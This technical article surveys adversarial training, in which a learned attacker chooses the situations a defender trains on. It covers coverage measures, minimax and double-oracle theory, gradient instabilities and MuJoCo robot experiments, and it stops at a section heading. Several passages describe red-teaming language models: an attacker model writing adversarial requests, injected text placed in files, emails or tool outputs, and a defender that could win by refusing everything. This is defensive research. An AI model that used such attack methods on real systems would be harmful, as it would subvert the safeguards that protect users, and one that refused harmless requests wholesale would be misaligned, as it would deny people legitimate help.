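# Adversarial Attackers as a Source of Training Data for Robust Defender Policies

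## Using an attacker to choose a defender's training states

Adversarial training is a family of machine learning methods in which an attacker looks for situations that make a defender fail, and the defender then practises on them. The defender is a program that makes decisions, such as one that steers a robot, plays a game, guards a computer network or answers questions as a language model. The attacker is a search procedure or a learned program whose score rises when the defender does badly. Researchers have used learned attackers on simulated robots since at least 2017, and the method has since reached commercial products. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that generated training material for GPT-5.6, one of the company's language models.

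Attackers are also useful for testing a finished system, where a single failure can be informative. Training is more demanding because the defender learns from the situations the attacker proposes. If the attacker never finds a weakness, the defender gets no direct practice on it. How well the method works therefore depends largely on which situations the attacker produces and how often.

### The training loop

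Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical scores. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) defines the basic terms. A state fully describes the situation at one moment. For a walking robot, it includes the angle and speed of every joint and the shape of the ground. The defender often receives only part of the state, called its observation. A policy is the rule that turns a state or an observation into an action, usually by giving each possible action a probability. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The program learns by adjusting its policy to raise the average value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where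 r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A reinforcement learner produces its own training data, because it learns from the states its trajectories pass through, whereas a photo classifier is given a dataset. The training-state distribution is how often each state appears in that data. It depends on where the runs start, how the environment responds and what the defender does. An attacker gives the designer another way to change it.

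Each round of the loop starts when the attacker proposes a situation. The defender acts in it, for a single reply or a whole trajectory, and a judge scores the outcome. In a simulator, the ordinary reward function can serve as the judge, and the attacker receives the defender's reward with the sign reversed. A learning algorithm then updates the defender, the attacker or both before the next round.

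The attacker learns to produce whatever the judge counts as failure, so much depends on the judge. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one language model plays both roles. It rewrites a harmful or harmless seed request as the attacker, then answers the rewritten version as the defender. A classifier then checks whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal. The attacker scores when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. Without the harmless seeds, the defender could win every round by refusing everything, and training would produce a useless model.

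The order in which the attacker and defender are updated also affects the training data. The simplest scheme trains an attacker once, freezes it, and trains the defender against it. Schott and colleagues point out that the defender can then overfit to that attacker and remain vulnerable to others. They also note that as the defender improves, it visits states that were absent from the frozen attacker's training, where the attacker's behaviour becomes unpredictable. The usual alternative is co-training, in which the two take turns. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) alternate between updating the defender several times with the attacker fixed and updating the attacker several times with the defender fixed. Shorter turns use data more efficiently but make learning less stable, because each side's opponent changes more quickly.

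### What the attacker can control

Pinto and colleagues' attacker applies forces at chosen points on a simulated robot's body while the robot tries to walk or balance. Related attackers falsify the defender's inputs, such as a camera image or a sensor reading. Schott and colleagues point out that pushes and false readings affect a trajectory differently. A push directly changes the next state, and therefore the states that follow, while a false reading affects them only if it changes the defender's action.

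Pinto and colleagues used forces because simulators never match the real world exactly, and they proposed treating the mismatch as an extra disturbance. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, acts like a force against the direction of motion at the point of contact, so a robot that has learned to cope with such forces should also cope with unfamiliar floors. This can only work where the available forces can imitate the real difference. The size of the force also matters. With no force, the method reduces to ordinary training, while an attacker with too much force can always stop the robot, which then has nothing to learn from.

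An attacker may instead control only an opponent's moves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) that this is often the realistic case: a pedestrian can step into the road but cannot edit the pixels in a car's camera. They trained attackers against simulated humanoid robots that had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The attacking blocker never stood up but won 86 percent of rounds, compared with 47 percent for a normal blocker. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 percent of rounds, so the blocker's contorted posture worked by changing what the runner observed. Every move in the attack was legal, but ordinary opponents had given the runner little practice against such postures.

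Other attackers choose the starting state or the whole level. *Adversarial Latent-State Training for Robust Policies in Partially Observable Domains* (Ahuja, 2026) studies an attacker that acts only before play begins, by choosing the distribution of hidden starting states, and tests this setup on the game Battleship. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), an attacker places the goal and obstacles in a maze. After the run starts, the defender's own actions determine which later states occur, so this kind of attacker has little control over situations late in a trajectory unless the simulator can start a run there.

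Scoring the attacker is also a problem in level design. If the score only measures the defender's failure, the attacker can maximize it by building a maze with an unreachable goal, which teaches the defender nothing. Dennis and colleagues instead score the attacker by regret, the gap between the best achievable result in a level and the defender's result. They estimate this gap using another learner that plays the same level. The attacker then gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both learners fail in it.

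An attacker against a language model writes some of the text that the model reads. This can be the user's entire request, as in Liu and colleagues' work, or part of the material the model reads while doing a task for someone else. Each training environment for GPT‑Red specifies which text the attacker controls, such as part of a file, the body of an email or the output of a software tool, and what counts as a successful attack. Physics does not limit a text attacker, so these specifications have to limit it, as a cap on force limits an attacker in robot training.

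### Random sampling, curricula and hard examples

An alternative to using an attacker is to draw situations at random from a fixed distribution. Designers call this domain randomization when they apply it to simulator settings such as friction, mass or sensor noise. The advantage of random sampling is that the designer knows in advance how often each situation should appear. A situation that makes up one percent of the distribution will make up about one percent of the draws, even if nobody expected it to cause trouble.

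Choosing training states at random is wasteful. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that random search becomes inefficient or even intractable when failures are rare, as they usually are in a mature system. Random draws also seldom produce structured layouts. Obstacles placed on a grid at random are unlikely to line up into walls, as Dennis and colleagues observe, so a defender can train on many random layouts and still be unable to navigate a maze.

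A curriculum selects situations by their difficulty, or by how much the defender is likely to learn from them, and changes the selection as the defender improves. The distinction between a curriculum and an attacker is not sharp, because an attacker can produce a curriculum that nobody designed. If the attacker is scored by regret, an easy level gives it no reward once the defender can solve it, so it has to build harder ones.

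The view of the attacker as a sampler of training data goes back to Pinto and colleagues. They started from robust control, which designs controllers that keep working when conditions differ from those planned for. They aimed to raise the average reward over the worst few percent of outcomes rather than over all outcomes, which requires training on trajectories from that worst few percent. An earlier method, EPOpt, got these trajectories by varying quantities such as friction and mass and keeping the worst runs. Pinto and colleagues instead trained an attacker to produce bad runs directly. They wrote that it "learns to sample hard examples" and compared this to hard-example mining. The force available to the attacker replaced the percentage as the setting that controls how bad the sampled runs are, with more force producing worse runs.

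Hard-example mining comes from computer vision. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, trace it to the face detectors that Sung and Poggio built in the mid-1990s. These detectors had to separate a few faces from a huge number of background patches, nearly all of them easy to classify. Sung and Poggio started with a small random set of patches, trained the detector, searched for patches that it wrongly classified as faces, added those to the set and trained again. Shrivastava and colleagues applied the same idea within every update. Their network computes its loss, a measure of error, on all of the thousands of candidate regions in an image. It discards regions that largely overlap one with a higher loss, then learns from the remaining regions with the highest loss.

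An attacker is like a hard-example miner up to a point. A miner scores every candidate before it chooses, so if training neglects some class of object, the loss on that class rises until the miner selects it again. An attacker has no complete list to score. It learns only from the situations it has tried, so it gets no signal from a group of failures it never enters, however serious they are. Shrivastava and colleagues' miner also explicitly removes near-duplicates, whereas an attacker with a flat reward per failure gets the same reward for repeating one weakness as for finding a new one.

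### Three meanings of coverage

When researchers ask whether an attacker "covers" the defender's situations, they can mean any of at least three quantities, and one can rise while another falls.

State coverage describes which states the data reach. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) measures it by dividing each dimension of the state space into bins and treating each cell of the resulting grid as one state. The result depends on how fine the grid is and which states it is measured against. Corso and colleagues warn that many states may be unreachable under any disturbance, in which case even a perfect search gets a low score against the full grid.

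Visit frequency is how often the data reach each state. In the small grid worlds of *SUN* (2026), a paper on exploration, every method reached every cell, but the methods differed substantially in entropy, which measures how evenly the visits are spread. Some unevenness is unavoidable. For example, a pendulum that has to build up momentum passes through the same slow positions many times before it reaches the rare ones. Corso and colleagues describe a stricter measure, star discrepancy, which is the largest difference between any block's share of the samples and its share of the space's volume.

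How often a state comes up matters more for training than for testing. A single visit can expose a failure in a test, but it will barely change a policy that learns in small steps from large batches.

A failure region is a set of related states in which the defender fails for the same reason, and failure-region coverage is the share of these regions that the data reach. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) lists this coverage as a separate goal from covering the space of inputs. It divides its search into three parts, which sample where a statistical model of the system is least certain, refine the boundaries of known failure regions, and draw samples from inside those regions. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*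 (2024), methods that search for individual failures tend to converge on one of them, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

A count of failures is a poor measure of any of this. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) warns that a larger count can reflect one behaviour observed many times, and that similar grid coverage can hide different failure behaviours. A high count with low state coverage is also ambiguous. In that paper, the search with the highest failure yield found a broader range of failure patterns than its rival while entering fewer grid cells. In *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025), more anomalies also came with low state coverage, but the paper interprets this as a sign of narrow sampling. *Curiosity-Driven Testing*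 sensibly reports state coverage, the number of crashes and the number of distinct crash types separately. Failure-region coverage is the hardest of these quantities to compute, because outside toy problems nobody knows how many regions there are.

### An example with two failure regions

Suppose a task has 10,000 possible starting states, and the defender fails in 101 of them. One hundred of these form failure region A, and the remaining one forms region B.

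Uniform random sampling with 1,000 draws lands in A about 10 times. Each draw misses B with probability 0.9999, so the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. An attacker that has already discovered A might spend 800 draws there and explore uniformly with the other 200. Its chance of hitting B would then be 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2 percent.

| | 1,000 uniform draws | 800 draws on A, 200 uniform |
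|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | about 10 | about 800 |
| Different states visited | about 950 | about 300 |
| Average visits to each state in A | 0.1 | about 8 |
| Chance of hitting B | 9.5% | 2% |

The attacker finds eighty times as many failures as uniform sampling does, and it visits nearly all of the hundred states in A, while uniform sampling visits about ten. But the attacker visits only a third as many different states overall and is almost five times less likely to reach B. Whether this tradeoff is acceptable depends on how serious a failure in B would be. If starting states are uniformly distributed in use, repairing A alone cuts the defender's failure rate from 1.01 percent to 0.01 percent, and the attacker supplies far more training data for that repair. If a failure in B means the robot falls on someone, 0.01 percent may still be too high.

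Once training has repaired A, the attacker gets no reward for proposing it. Liu and colleagues expect this to drive the attacker toward new and more diverse attacks. In the example, that depends on what the attacker does with the 800 draws it had been using on A. If it spreads all 1,000 draws uniformly, its chance of hitting B rises to 9.5 percent a round, the same as random sampling had from the start. If it keeps proposing A, the chance stays at 2 percent, and it needs about 35 rounds for an even chance of finding B, compared with 7 with uniform draws.

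Once the attacker has found B, it again has an advantage over uniform sampling. Uniform sampling hits B once in 10,000 draws on average, so the defender would need about a million draws to practice there a hundred times. The attacker can supply those hundred visits in the next round.

The example is harder for attackers than many real searches, which often have hints, because nothing indicates that a search is getting close to B. A simulator can report how narrowly two aircraft missed each other, and a search that follows shrinking miss distances will find some collisions much faster than uniform draws would. Gleave and colleagues' robots were more like this easier case. Further training against an attacker protected the defender from that attacker, but rerunning the attack method exposed another weakness, which the new attacker exploited through physical interference.

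The defender still needs some practice in region A after its weakness there is repaired. If the attacker moves its 800 draws to B, region A receives about 2 draws in 1,000, fewer than random sampling would give it, and the defender may forget what it learned. The attacker can then exploit A again, and the cycle can repeat. Schott and colleagues describe this forgetting and oscillation in defenders that train too hard against the latest attacker. One remedy in their survey is to keep a population of attackers, including old versions, and draw each round's opponent from it.

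## What theory says the training states must cover

Whether a population of old attackers is enough depends on what the defender should achieve. The usual goal is to do as well as possible against the worst attack that the designer allows. Write L(d, a) for the average loss when defender d faces attack a, where the loss may be a failure rate or a reward with its sign reversed. The minimax objective is

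min_d max_a L(d, a).

The inner maximum is the loss from the best response to d, which is the attack that harms d most. The outer minimum selects the defender whose best response does the least harm. Only permitted attacks count, so a robot that solves the problem for pushes up to 50 newtons has no guarantee at 60 newtons.

This makes training a zero-sum game, in which one side's loss is the other side's gain. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. In a finite zero-sum game where both sides may randomize, every equilibrium gives the defender the same average loss, called the value of the game. A defender that plays its equilibrium strategy loses no more than this on average, whatever the attacker does.

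### From the worst run to the worst few percent

Pinto and colleagues target the average reward over the worst few percent of runs, which is milder than targeting the strict worst case. An attacker that minimizes reward will select exactly those runs if the designer limits it in the right way.

Suppose a simulator produces 100 equally likely runs, and an attacker may change how often each run occurs, as long as no run becomes more than 20 times as likely as before. Each run starts at 1 percent, so the cap is 20 percent. To push the average reward as low as possible, the attacker puts 20 percent on each of the five worst runs and nothing on the rest. The defender then trains on the worst 5 percent. More generally, if p(τ) is the ordinary probability of trajectory τ and R(τ) is its reward, then

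average reward over the worst fraction α = min_q Σ q(τ)R(τ), where q(τ) ≤ p(τ)/α for every τ.

With no cap at all, the attacker would put all its weight on the single worst run, which is the strict worst case again.

A learned attacker only approximates this. It chooses forces, and limiting the force does not limit how much likelier a run becomes. Some forces produce runs that would almost never occur under ordinary variation, while some bad runs, such as those caused by a faulty sensor, may be impossible to produce with any force. An attacker that has learned one way to trip a robot may also keep producing similar runs that cover only a small part of the worst 5 percent. An exact equivalence exists for a related goal. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* uses the fact that a learner with an exponential utility, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes,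 has the same optimal policy as a defender in a game against a hypothetical attacker.

### Cycling, averaging and the double oracle method

Rock-paper-scissors shows what can go wrong when each side trains only against the other's latest version. If the defender plays rock, the attacker learns paper. The defender then learns scissors, the attacker rock, the defender paper and the attacker scissors. The sixth update returns the defender to rock, which still loses to paper every time. Yet each update looks like a success, because the side that has just trained wins every round.

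*PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) works through the same cycle in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. It also reports ten rounds of alternating retraining on four games, including a simulated robot game and StarCraft II. Training did not settle in any of them.

Averaging over past opponents breaks the cycle. In fictitious play, each side responds to the other side's whole history of play. Once an attacker's history contains rock, paper and scissors in equal shares, no single reply beats it on average. In two-player zero-sum games, each side's average play approaches an equilibrium, even if the individual moves keep cycling.

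No-regret learning generalizes the idea. "Regret" here means how much worse a player did, per round, than the best single strategy would have done in hindsight, which differs from the regret that scores level designers. Let the defender's regret be at most r_D and the attacker's at most r_A. If d̄ and ā are the two players' average strategies, then

max_a L(d̄, a) − r_A ≤ average loss so far ≤ min_d L(d, ā) + r_D.

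No attack mixture can force a loss greater than the game's value, so the right-hand side is at most the value plus r_D. The worst-case loss of d̄ is therefore within r_A + r_D of the best that any defender could achieve. This guarantee applies to the average strategy, and the latest defender may still be easy to beat. To use the average strategy with neural networks, a designer has to keep the old defenders and draw one at random for each run, or train another network to imitate the mixture. Averaging the networks' weights produces a different policy without this guarantee.

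The double oracle method builds the population more selectively. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, developed it for a robot that has to cross a mapped building while an opponent hides sensors. The method repeats three steps:

1. Solve a restricted game that contains only the routes and sensor placements found so far. The solution is a mixture of routes and a mixture of placements.
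2. Search all routes for the best response to the mixture of placements, and all placements for the best response to the mixture of routes.
3. Add both responses to the restricted game. Stop when neither improves on the current solution by more than a chosen amount.

In rock-paper-scissors, if both sides start with rock, they both add paper and then scissors. The solution is then to play each move a third of the time, and no response improves on it. In the sensor problem, the method can stop well before it has added every option. One map had 328 possible sensor placements, and the method finished in 47 rounds, so it added at most 47 of them, about one in seven, to the restricted game. It took 8.4 seconds, while solving the full game directly took 104 seconds.

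Exact searches are rarely possible in larger games. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) replaces them with deep reinforcement learning in a method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). Older methods are special cases of PSRO that differ only in how they weight past opponents. Alternating best responses puts all the weight on the newest opponent, fictitious play weights all past opponents equally, and double oracle takes its weights from the equilibrium of the restricted game.

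The weights also determine which states the training covers. Lanctot and colleagues warn that a policy trained only against equilibrium opponents may not generalize to parts of the game that no equilibrium strategy reaches. They therefore give every stored opponent a minimum probability, so that weak and outdated ones keep appearing in the data.

*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any rule that sets the weights using only the results among stored strategies, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches it only after adding every strategy. Yet in one of these games with 100 strategies, the equilibrium might mix only three of them, and a rule with access to all the payoffs could reach it within five rounds. Nobody has all the payoffs of a large game, so the paper's practical method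 trains several candidate strategies and keeps the one that appears to improve the population most. It estimates the improvement by searching for attacks on each candidate population, so its results depend on how well that search finds them.

### The limit set by the attack search

All of these methods depend on how close the search comes to the true best response. Suppose the defender d is the solution of a restricted game with value v, so that no stored attack causes an average loss above v. A final search finds an attack a′ that causes a loss of at most v + δ, and training stops because δ is small. If the true best response causes at most ε more loss than a′, then

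max_a L(d, a) ≤ L(d, a′) + ε ≤ v + δ + ε.

The designer can estimate v and δ from recorded runs, but not ε, which depends on an attack that the search failed to find. Suppose the defender fails 2 percent of the time against stored attacks and 3 percent against the attack found by the final search. The true worst-case failure rate is then at most 3.5 percent if ε is half a percentage point, but could be as high as 43 percent if ε is 40 points, and the training curve would look the same either way.

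In the earlier example with 10,000 starting states, ε can reach 100 percentage points. Once training has fixed the defender's failures in region A, an attacker that has never entered region B finds no failures, so v and δ are both zero. But an attack that always starts in B makes the defender fail every time.

In McMahan and colleagues' sensor problem, the program could check every placement, so the loss from the best attack it found was an upper bound on the worst-case loss. A learned attacker can miss stronger attacks, so the loss it finds is only a lower bound, and the worst case may be much worse. The two bounds are easy to confuse because the same step of the same algorithm produces both.

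*Online Double Oracle* (2021) proves a similar bound for finite games. If every search comes within ε of the best response, double oracle stops at a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain more than ε by changing strategy. Search error also limits averaging methods. *Approximation Algorithms for Smallest Intersecting Balls* (2024), which solves geometry problems as games, shows that this error adds to the error from stopping after a limited number of rounds. Extra rounds reduce only the error from stopping early.

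Exploitability measures how much higher the defender's worst-case loss is than that of the most robust defender possible, so bounding it also requires knowing how well the search for defenders worked. Suppose the last search for a better defender lowered the loss by at most δ_D and came within ε_D of the lowest possible loss against the attacker's mixture. The value of the full game is then at least v − δ_D − ε_D, so exploitability is at most δ + ε + δ_D + ε_D. The training curve does not show ε or ε_D.

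A designer can put a lower bound on ε by running a different attacker. If it raises the failure rate from 3 to 20 percent, ε was at least 17 percentage points. If it doesn't raise the failure rate, ε may still be large. An upper bound requires an exhaustive search or some known structure. For example, suppose that moving the spot where a push lands by one centimetre changes the failure rate by at most one percentage point. If every possible spot is within half a centimetre of one the search has tested, ε is at most half a percentage point. Nobody has a comparable rule for how much a language model's behaviour can change when one word of a request changes.

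The unknown ε can also grow during training. The defender learns to resist the attacks that are easiest to find, and the remaining ones may be harder for the same search to find. A falling attack success rate may therefore mean that the defender has improved, or that the attacker has stopped improving or narrowed to a few familiar attacks.

### How often training must reach each state

Even a search that finds the right attack may supply too few examples of it. The distribution-mismatch coefficient, an idea that goes back to work by Kakade and Langford in 2002, measures the shortage. Let d_train(s) be the share of training data from state s, and d_attack(s) the share of time the defender would spend in s under the attack that matters. The coefficient C is the largest value of d_attack(s)/d_train(s) over all states. If e(s) is the defender's error in state s, then

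Σ d_attack(s)e(s) ≤ C × Σ d_train(s)e(s).

In words, the average error under attack is at most C times the average training error. Suppose a walking robot spends 0.1 percent of its training steps in one awkward posture, and an attacker can keep it there 20 percent of the time. The ratio of these two frequencies is 200. A defender that always errs in this posture and never elsewhere has a training error of 0.1 percent and an error under attack of 20 percent. If training never reaches the posture, the ratio is infinite and the inequality doesn't limit the error under attack.

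In the example with two failure regions, uniform sampling gives each state a share of 1 in 10,000, so an attack that always starts in one chosen state has a ratio of 10,000, whichever state it is. The attacker that takes 800 of its 1,000 draws from region A lowers the ratio to about 125 for states in A, but raises it to 50,000 for states in region B, because only its 200 uniform draws can land there. Judged by the coefficient, this attacker's data are about 80 times better than uniform data for the failures it has found, but five times worse for the one it has missed.

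A high ratio is a warning but does not prove that the defender will fail. The inequality treats every state separately, whereas a neural network may handle an unseen posture that resembles others in the data. It is also hard to know which ratio to compute, because the relevant attack is the best response to the finished defender, and that attack changes as the defender learns.

### Data from outside the equilibrium

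*When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) proves that in a two-player zero-sum game, a fixed dataset of the equilibrium attacker playing the equilibrium defender may not be enough to identify the equilibrium, however large the dataset is. By contrast, in a decision problem with no opponent, data that cover the optimal policy are enough to learn it.

The proof uses two small games. In each, the defender chooses between defences D1 and D2 to raise its reward, and the attacker chooses between attacks A1 and A2 to lower it.

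| Pair | Defender's reward in game 1 | Defender's reward in game 2 | In the dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 against A1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | yes |
| D1 against A2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes |
| D2 against A1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| D2 against A2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | yes |

The equilibrium is D1 against A1 in game 1 and D2 against A2 in game 2, and the dataset contains both pairs. But the games differ only in the missing row, so no amount of this data can show which game the players are in. If the defender chooses D2 in game 1, the attacker replies with A1 and the reward is zero. The best hedge is to choose each defence half the time, which guarantees a reward 0.125 below the equilibrium reward in either game.

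The missing pair is an attack on the equilibrium defence in game 2, and an alternative defence against the equilibrium attack in game 1. A learner needs the first kind of data to tell whether a defence is safe, and the second to tell whether a better one exists. Cui and Du therefore require the data to cover the equilibrium defender against every attack, and the equilibrium attacker against every defence. They call this unilateral concentration, because only one side departs from the equilibrium at a time. They prove that no weaker coverage condition is enough, and give an algorithm that works under this one.

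The condition still requires much less than full coverage. In a one-step game with ten defences, ten attacks and an equilibrium that uses one of each, the data must cover 19 of the 100 pairs. How often each required pair appears also matters. The error bound of Cui and Du's algorithm grows with the square root of C*/n, where n is the number of samples and C* is the largest mismatch ratio among the required pairs. If C* rises from 10 to 1,000, the learner needs 100 times as much data for the same guarantee.

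A live attacker can collect the pairs that a fixed dataset is missing, because it searches for a best response by trying departures from its current strategy. But it may skip attacks that look weak, such as Gleave and colleagues' blocker, which won without standing up.

### When gradient training breaks down

Most attackers and defenders are neural networks that learn by gradient steps, which are small changes to the weights in the direction that improves the score. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tested this kind of training in linear-quadratic systems, which are simple enough to solve exactly. In their one-dimensional example, the next state x′ and the cost of each step are

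x′ = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w, cost = x² + u² − 2.0736w².

The defender picks the control u to lower the total cost, and the attacker picks the disturbance w to raise it. The last term penalizes the attacker for large disturbances. Without control, the state grows 2.7-fold at every step.

A defender that sets u = 4.6x keeps the system stable when there is no attacker, and the state shrinks to 63 percent of its size at each step. But if training improves the attacker while this defender stays fixed, the attacker can make the state grow without limit. The damage then exceeds the penalty for the disturbance, so there is no best attack for training to converge to.

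The second failure starts from a stronger defender, u = 6.6x, against which the attacker does have a well-defined best response. Training finds that attack, freezes it and then improves the defender, which also destabilizes the system. The frozen attacker's disturbance is proportional to the state, so the defender can increase the attacker's penalty by letting the state grow. The defender's recorded objective then falls without limit while it loses control of the system. Both failures occur even with step sizes of one ten-billionth.

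Zhang, Hu and Başar also give a procedure that takes one small defender step, retrains the attacker until it reaches its best response, and repeats. In this setting, the defender provably converges to the equilibrium if it can withstand the attacker's best response at the start. This condition is demanding because it assumes some of the robustness that training is supposed to create, but they also offer a way to meet it by reducing how much the system amplifies disturbances. In their simulations, switching sides after every step often worked from a good starting point, while long turns could destabilize the same system. Pinto and colleagues' warning that short turns are less stable therefore does not always hold.

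Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) observe in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that when a system is hard to stabilize, learning a powerful attack is easier than learning a stable controller. An attacker that is too strong can bias the sampled data and even leave the defender less robust.

Gradient training can also stop at a point that isn't an equilibrium. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies the payoff θ²ω² − θω, where the defender picks θ to raise it and the attacker picks ω to lower it. The equilibrium is at θ = ω = 0. At θ = 1 and ω = 0.5, both slopes are zero, so neither side moves. The attacker has found its best reply, but the defender is at the lowest point of its payoff curve and would gain by moving in either direction. The paper proves that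 standard gradient methods end at points like this whenever they start with θω above 0.5.

### Three proposed remedies

To address this, Kamalaruban and colleagues add random noise to every update, so that training samples from many policies instead of settling on one. They prove that, from a stuck point like the one above, the noise moves the players toward the equilibrium on average. The proof covers only the simple payoffs and does not show that the players reach the equilibrium. In their robot simulations, the noisy method did better than standard ones. Even without the attacker's objective, it did about as well as noise-free training against an attacker, or better. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the noise, which makes it harder to tell how much comes from the attacker's choice of states.

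*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) models the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. This matches real use, where a developer releases a defender and attackers then study it. The order matters when players cannot randomize their moves. In rock-paper-scissors, a defender that must commit to one move first always loses, but it would always win if it moved second.

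Their defender's update includes an estimate of how the attacker will react to the change, whereas ordinary gradient training treats the attacker as fixed. They also score the attacker partly by regret, as Dennis and colleagues do. The convergence guarantee is local, meaning training settles at a point that no small change improves, so a much better defender may exist elsewhere. The update also needs second derivatives, whose number grows with the square of the number of weights. A network with a billion weights would have about 10¹⁸, so any practical version has to use approximations.

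Guo and colleagues' method, PATROL, has the most ambitious guarantee. It trains several pairs of players and updates each player against the strongest opponent in the population. The paper presents a proof that this training approaches an equilibrium, which guarantees a minimum performance against any attacker in the game. PATROL reached the equilibrium every time in seven toy games, including one with the payoff on which gradient methods get stuck in Kamalaruban and colleagues' analysis. In larger games, newly trained attackers did no better on average against PATROL's defenders than the attackers those defenders had trained with.

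The proof assumes that the population is large enough to contain the true best response, which means that ε is zero in the bound above. The experiments used two pairs of players, and adding a third made little difference to results against ordinary opponents, but this does not show that a population of two contains the best response. The proof also derives an inequality between one update and the next, then applies a similar one between the current policy and the equilibrium, which may be far away. The second inequality holds for payoffs with a single smooth peak, but it can fail for the more irregular payoffs that the theorem is meant to include. The experiments are good evidence that PATROL improves on ordinary self-play, in which a policy trains against copies of itself, but they do not certify it against every possible attacker.

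### Assumptions that fail for large neural networks

The inequality with v, δ and ε holds for any defender and any set of attacks, including neural network defenders and text attacks, but the convergence guarantees require much stronger assumptions.

Double oracle's original proof relies on a finite list of strategies, all of which the method must go through in the worst case. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (word pieces) can receive about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token requests, so a guarantee that the method eventually finishes has no practical value. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020) proves, without requiring a finite list, that the method comes within any chosen distance of an equilibrium in finitely many steps. This proof still requires true best responses, which a learned attacker cannot guarantee.

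Many convergence proofs for gradient methods also assume that the loss is bowl-shaped in each player's weights. Huang and colleagues point out that this is false for neural networks, so the solution can depend on which side commits first. Mixing over many networks makes the order irrelevant in principle, but a company usually releases only one. Guo and colleagues require a smooth payoff. This is less of a problem for the weights of a model that picks its words at random, because a small change in the weights changes the probabilities only slightly. It is a bigger problem for an attacker that searches over text, because words don't vary continuously.

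Cui and Du's result assumes that the learner can keep a separate estimate for every state. The required data grow with the number of states, which makes the bound useless for images or text. A neural network shares what it learns between states, so it may need far fewer examples than the bound implies. But sharing also means that an update that repairs one failure region can undo a repair in another, which can't happen with separate estimates. None of these results measures how far a repair spreads through a large network.

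## Learned disturbances compared with random ones in simulated control

Simulated robots make it easy to measure how widely training against an attacker helps a defender. Researchers train one defender against an attacker and another without one, then test both in conditions that neither has met. Some tests change the physics without adding an attacker, for example by making the robot heavier or the floor more slippery, to see whether practice against pushes helps with other kinds of trouble. Others freeze the trained defender and train a new attacker against it, which gives a lower bound on the defender's worst-case loss. A defender that passes one kind of test may still fail the other.

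Neither test alone can show that the attacker chose its disturbances well. That requires comparison with a third defender trained against random disturbances of about the same size. Most published experiments don't include such a defender.

### The 2017 experiments

Pinto and colleagues used five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: balancing a pole on a cart, and moving forward as a swimmer, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker or a "half-cheetah", which has a torso and two legs. The attacker and the defender were small neural networks that started with random weights and saw the same state at every step. They took turns learning with TRPO, an algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in one update. Training lasted 100 rounds on the pole task and 500 on each of the others.

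The designers chose where the attacker could push based on what they knew about each body's weak points. It could push the pole at its centre, the hopper on its foot, the walker on both feet, and the half-cheetah on both feet and the torso. The pushes it learned make mechanical sense. For example, when the pole is upright and the cart is moving fast, the attacker pushes the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart has to speed up to stay under it. A push the other way would do less harm, because the cart could slow down. The designers also capped the force, because very large forces make learning unstable even before they make the task impossible.

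As a baseline, Pinto and colleagues trained policies with TRPO and no attacker, using 50 random starts per task. With no disturbance at test time, the best adversarially trained policy scored 5,444 on the half-cheetah, compared with 5,093 for the best baseline policy, and 5,854 on the walker, compared with 5,418. The two methods were almost level on the hopper (3,590 and 3,614) and the swimmer (354 and 358), and both scored 1,000 on the pole. When the researchers changed the robot's mass, the friction or both, the adversarially trained policies kept more of their reward in most conditions, though the paper shows these results only in plots. They also did better against a new attacker, which is less surprising because they had trained against similar ones. No policy in the experiment trained with random pushes, so the benefit could have come from pushes of any kind, not specifically learned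 ones.

### How a defender overfits to one attacker

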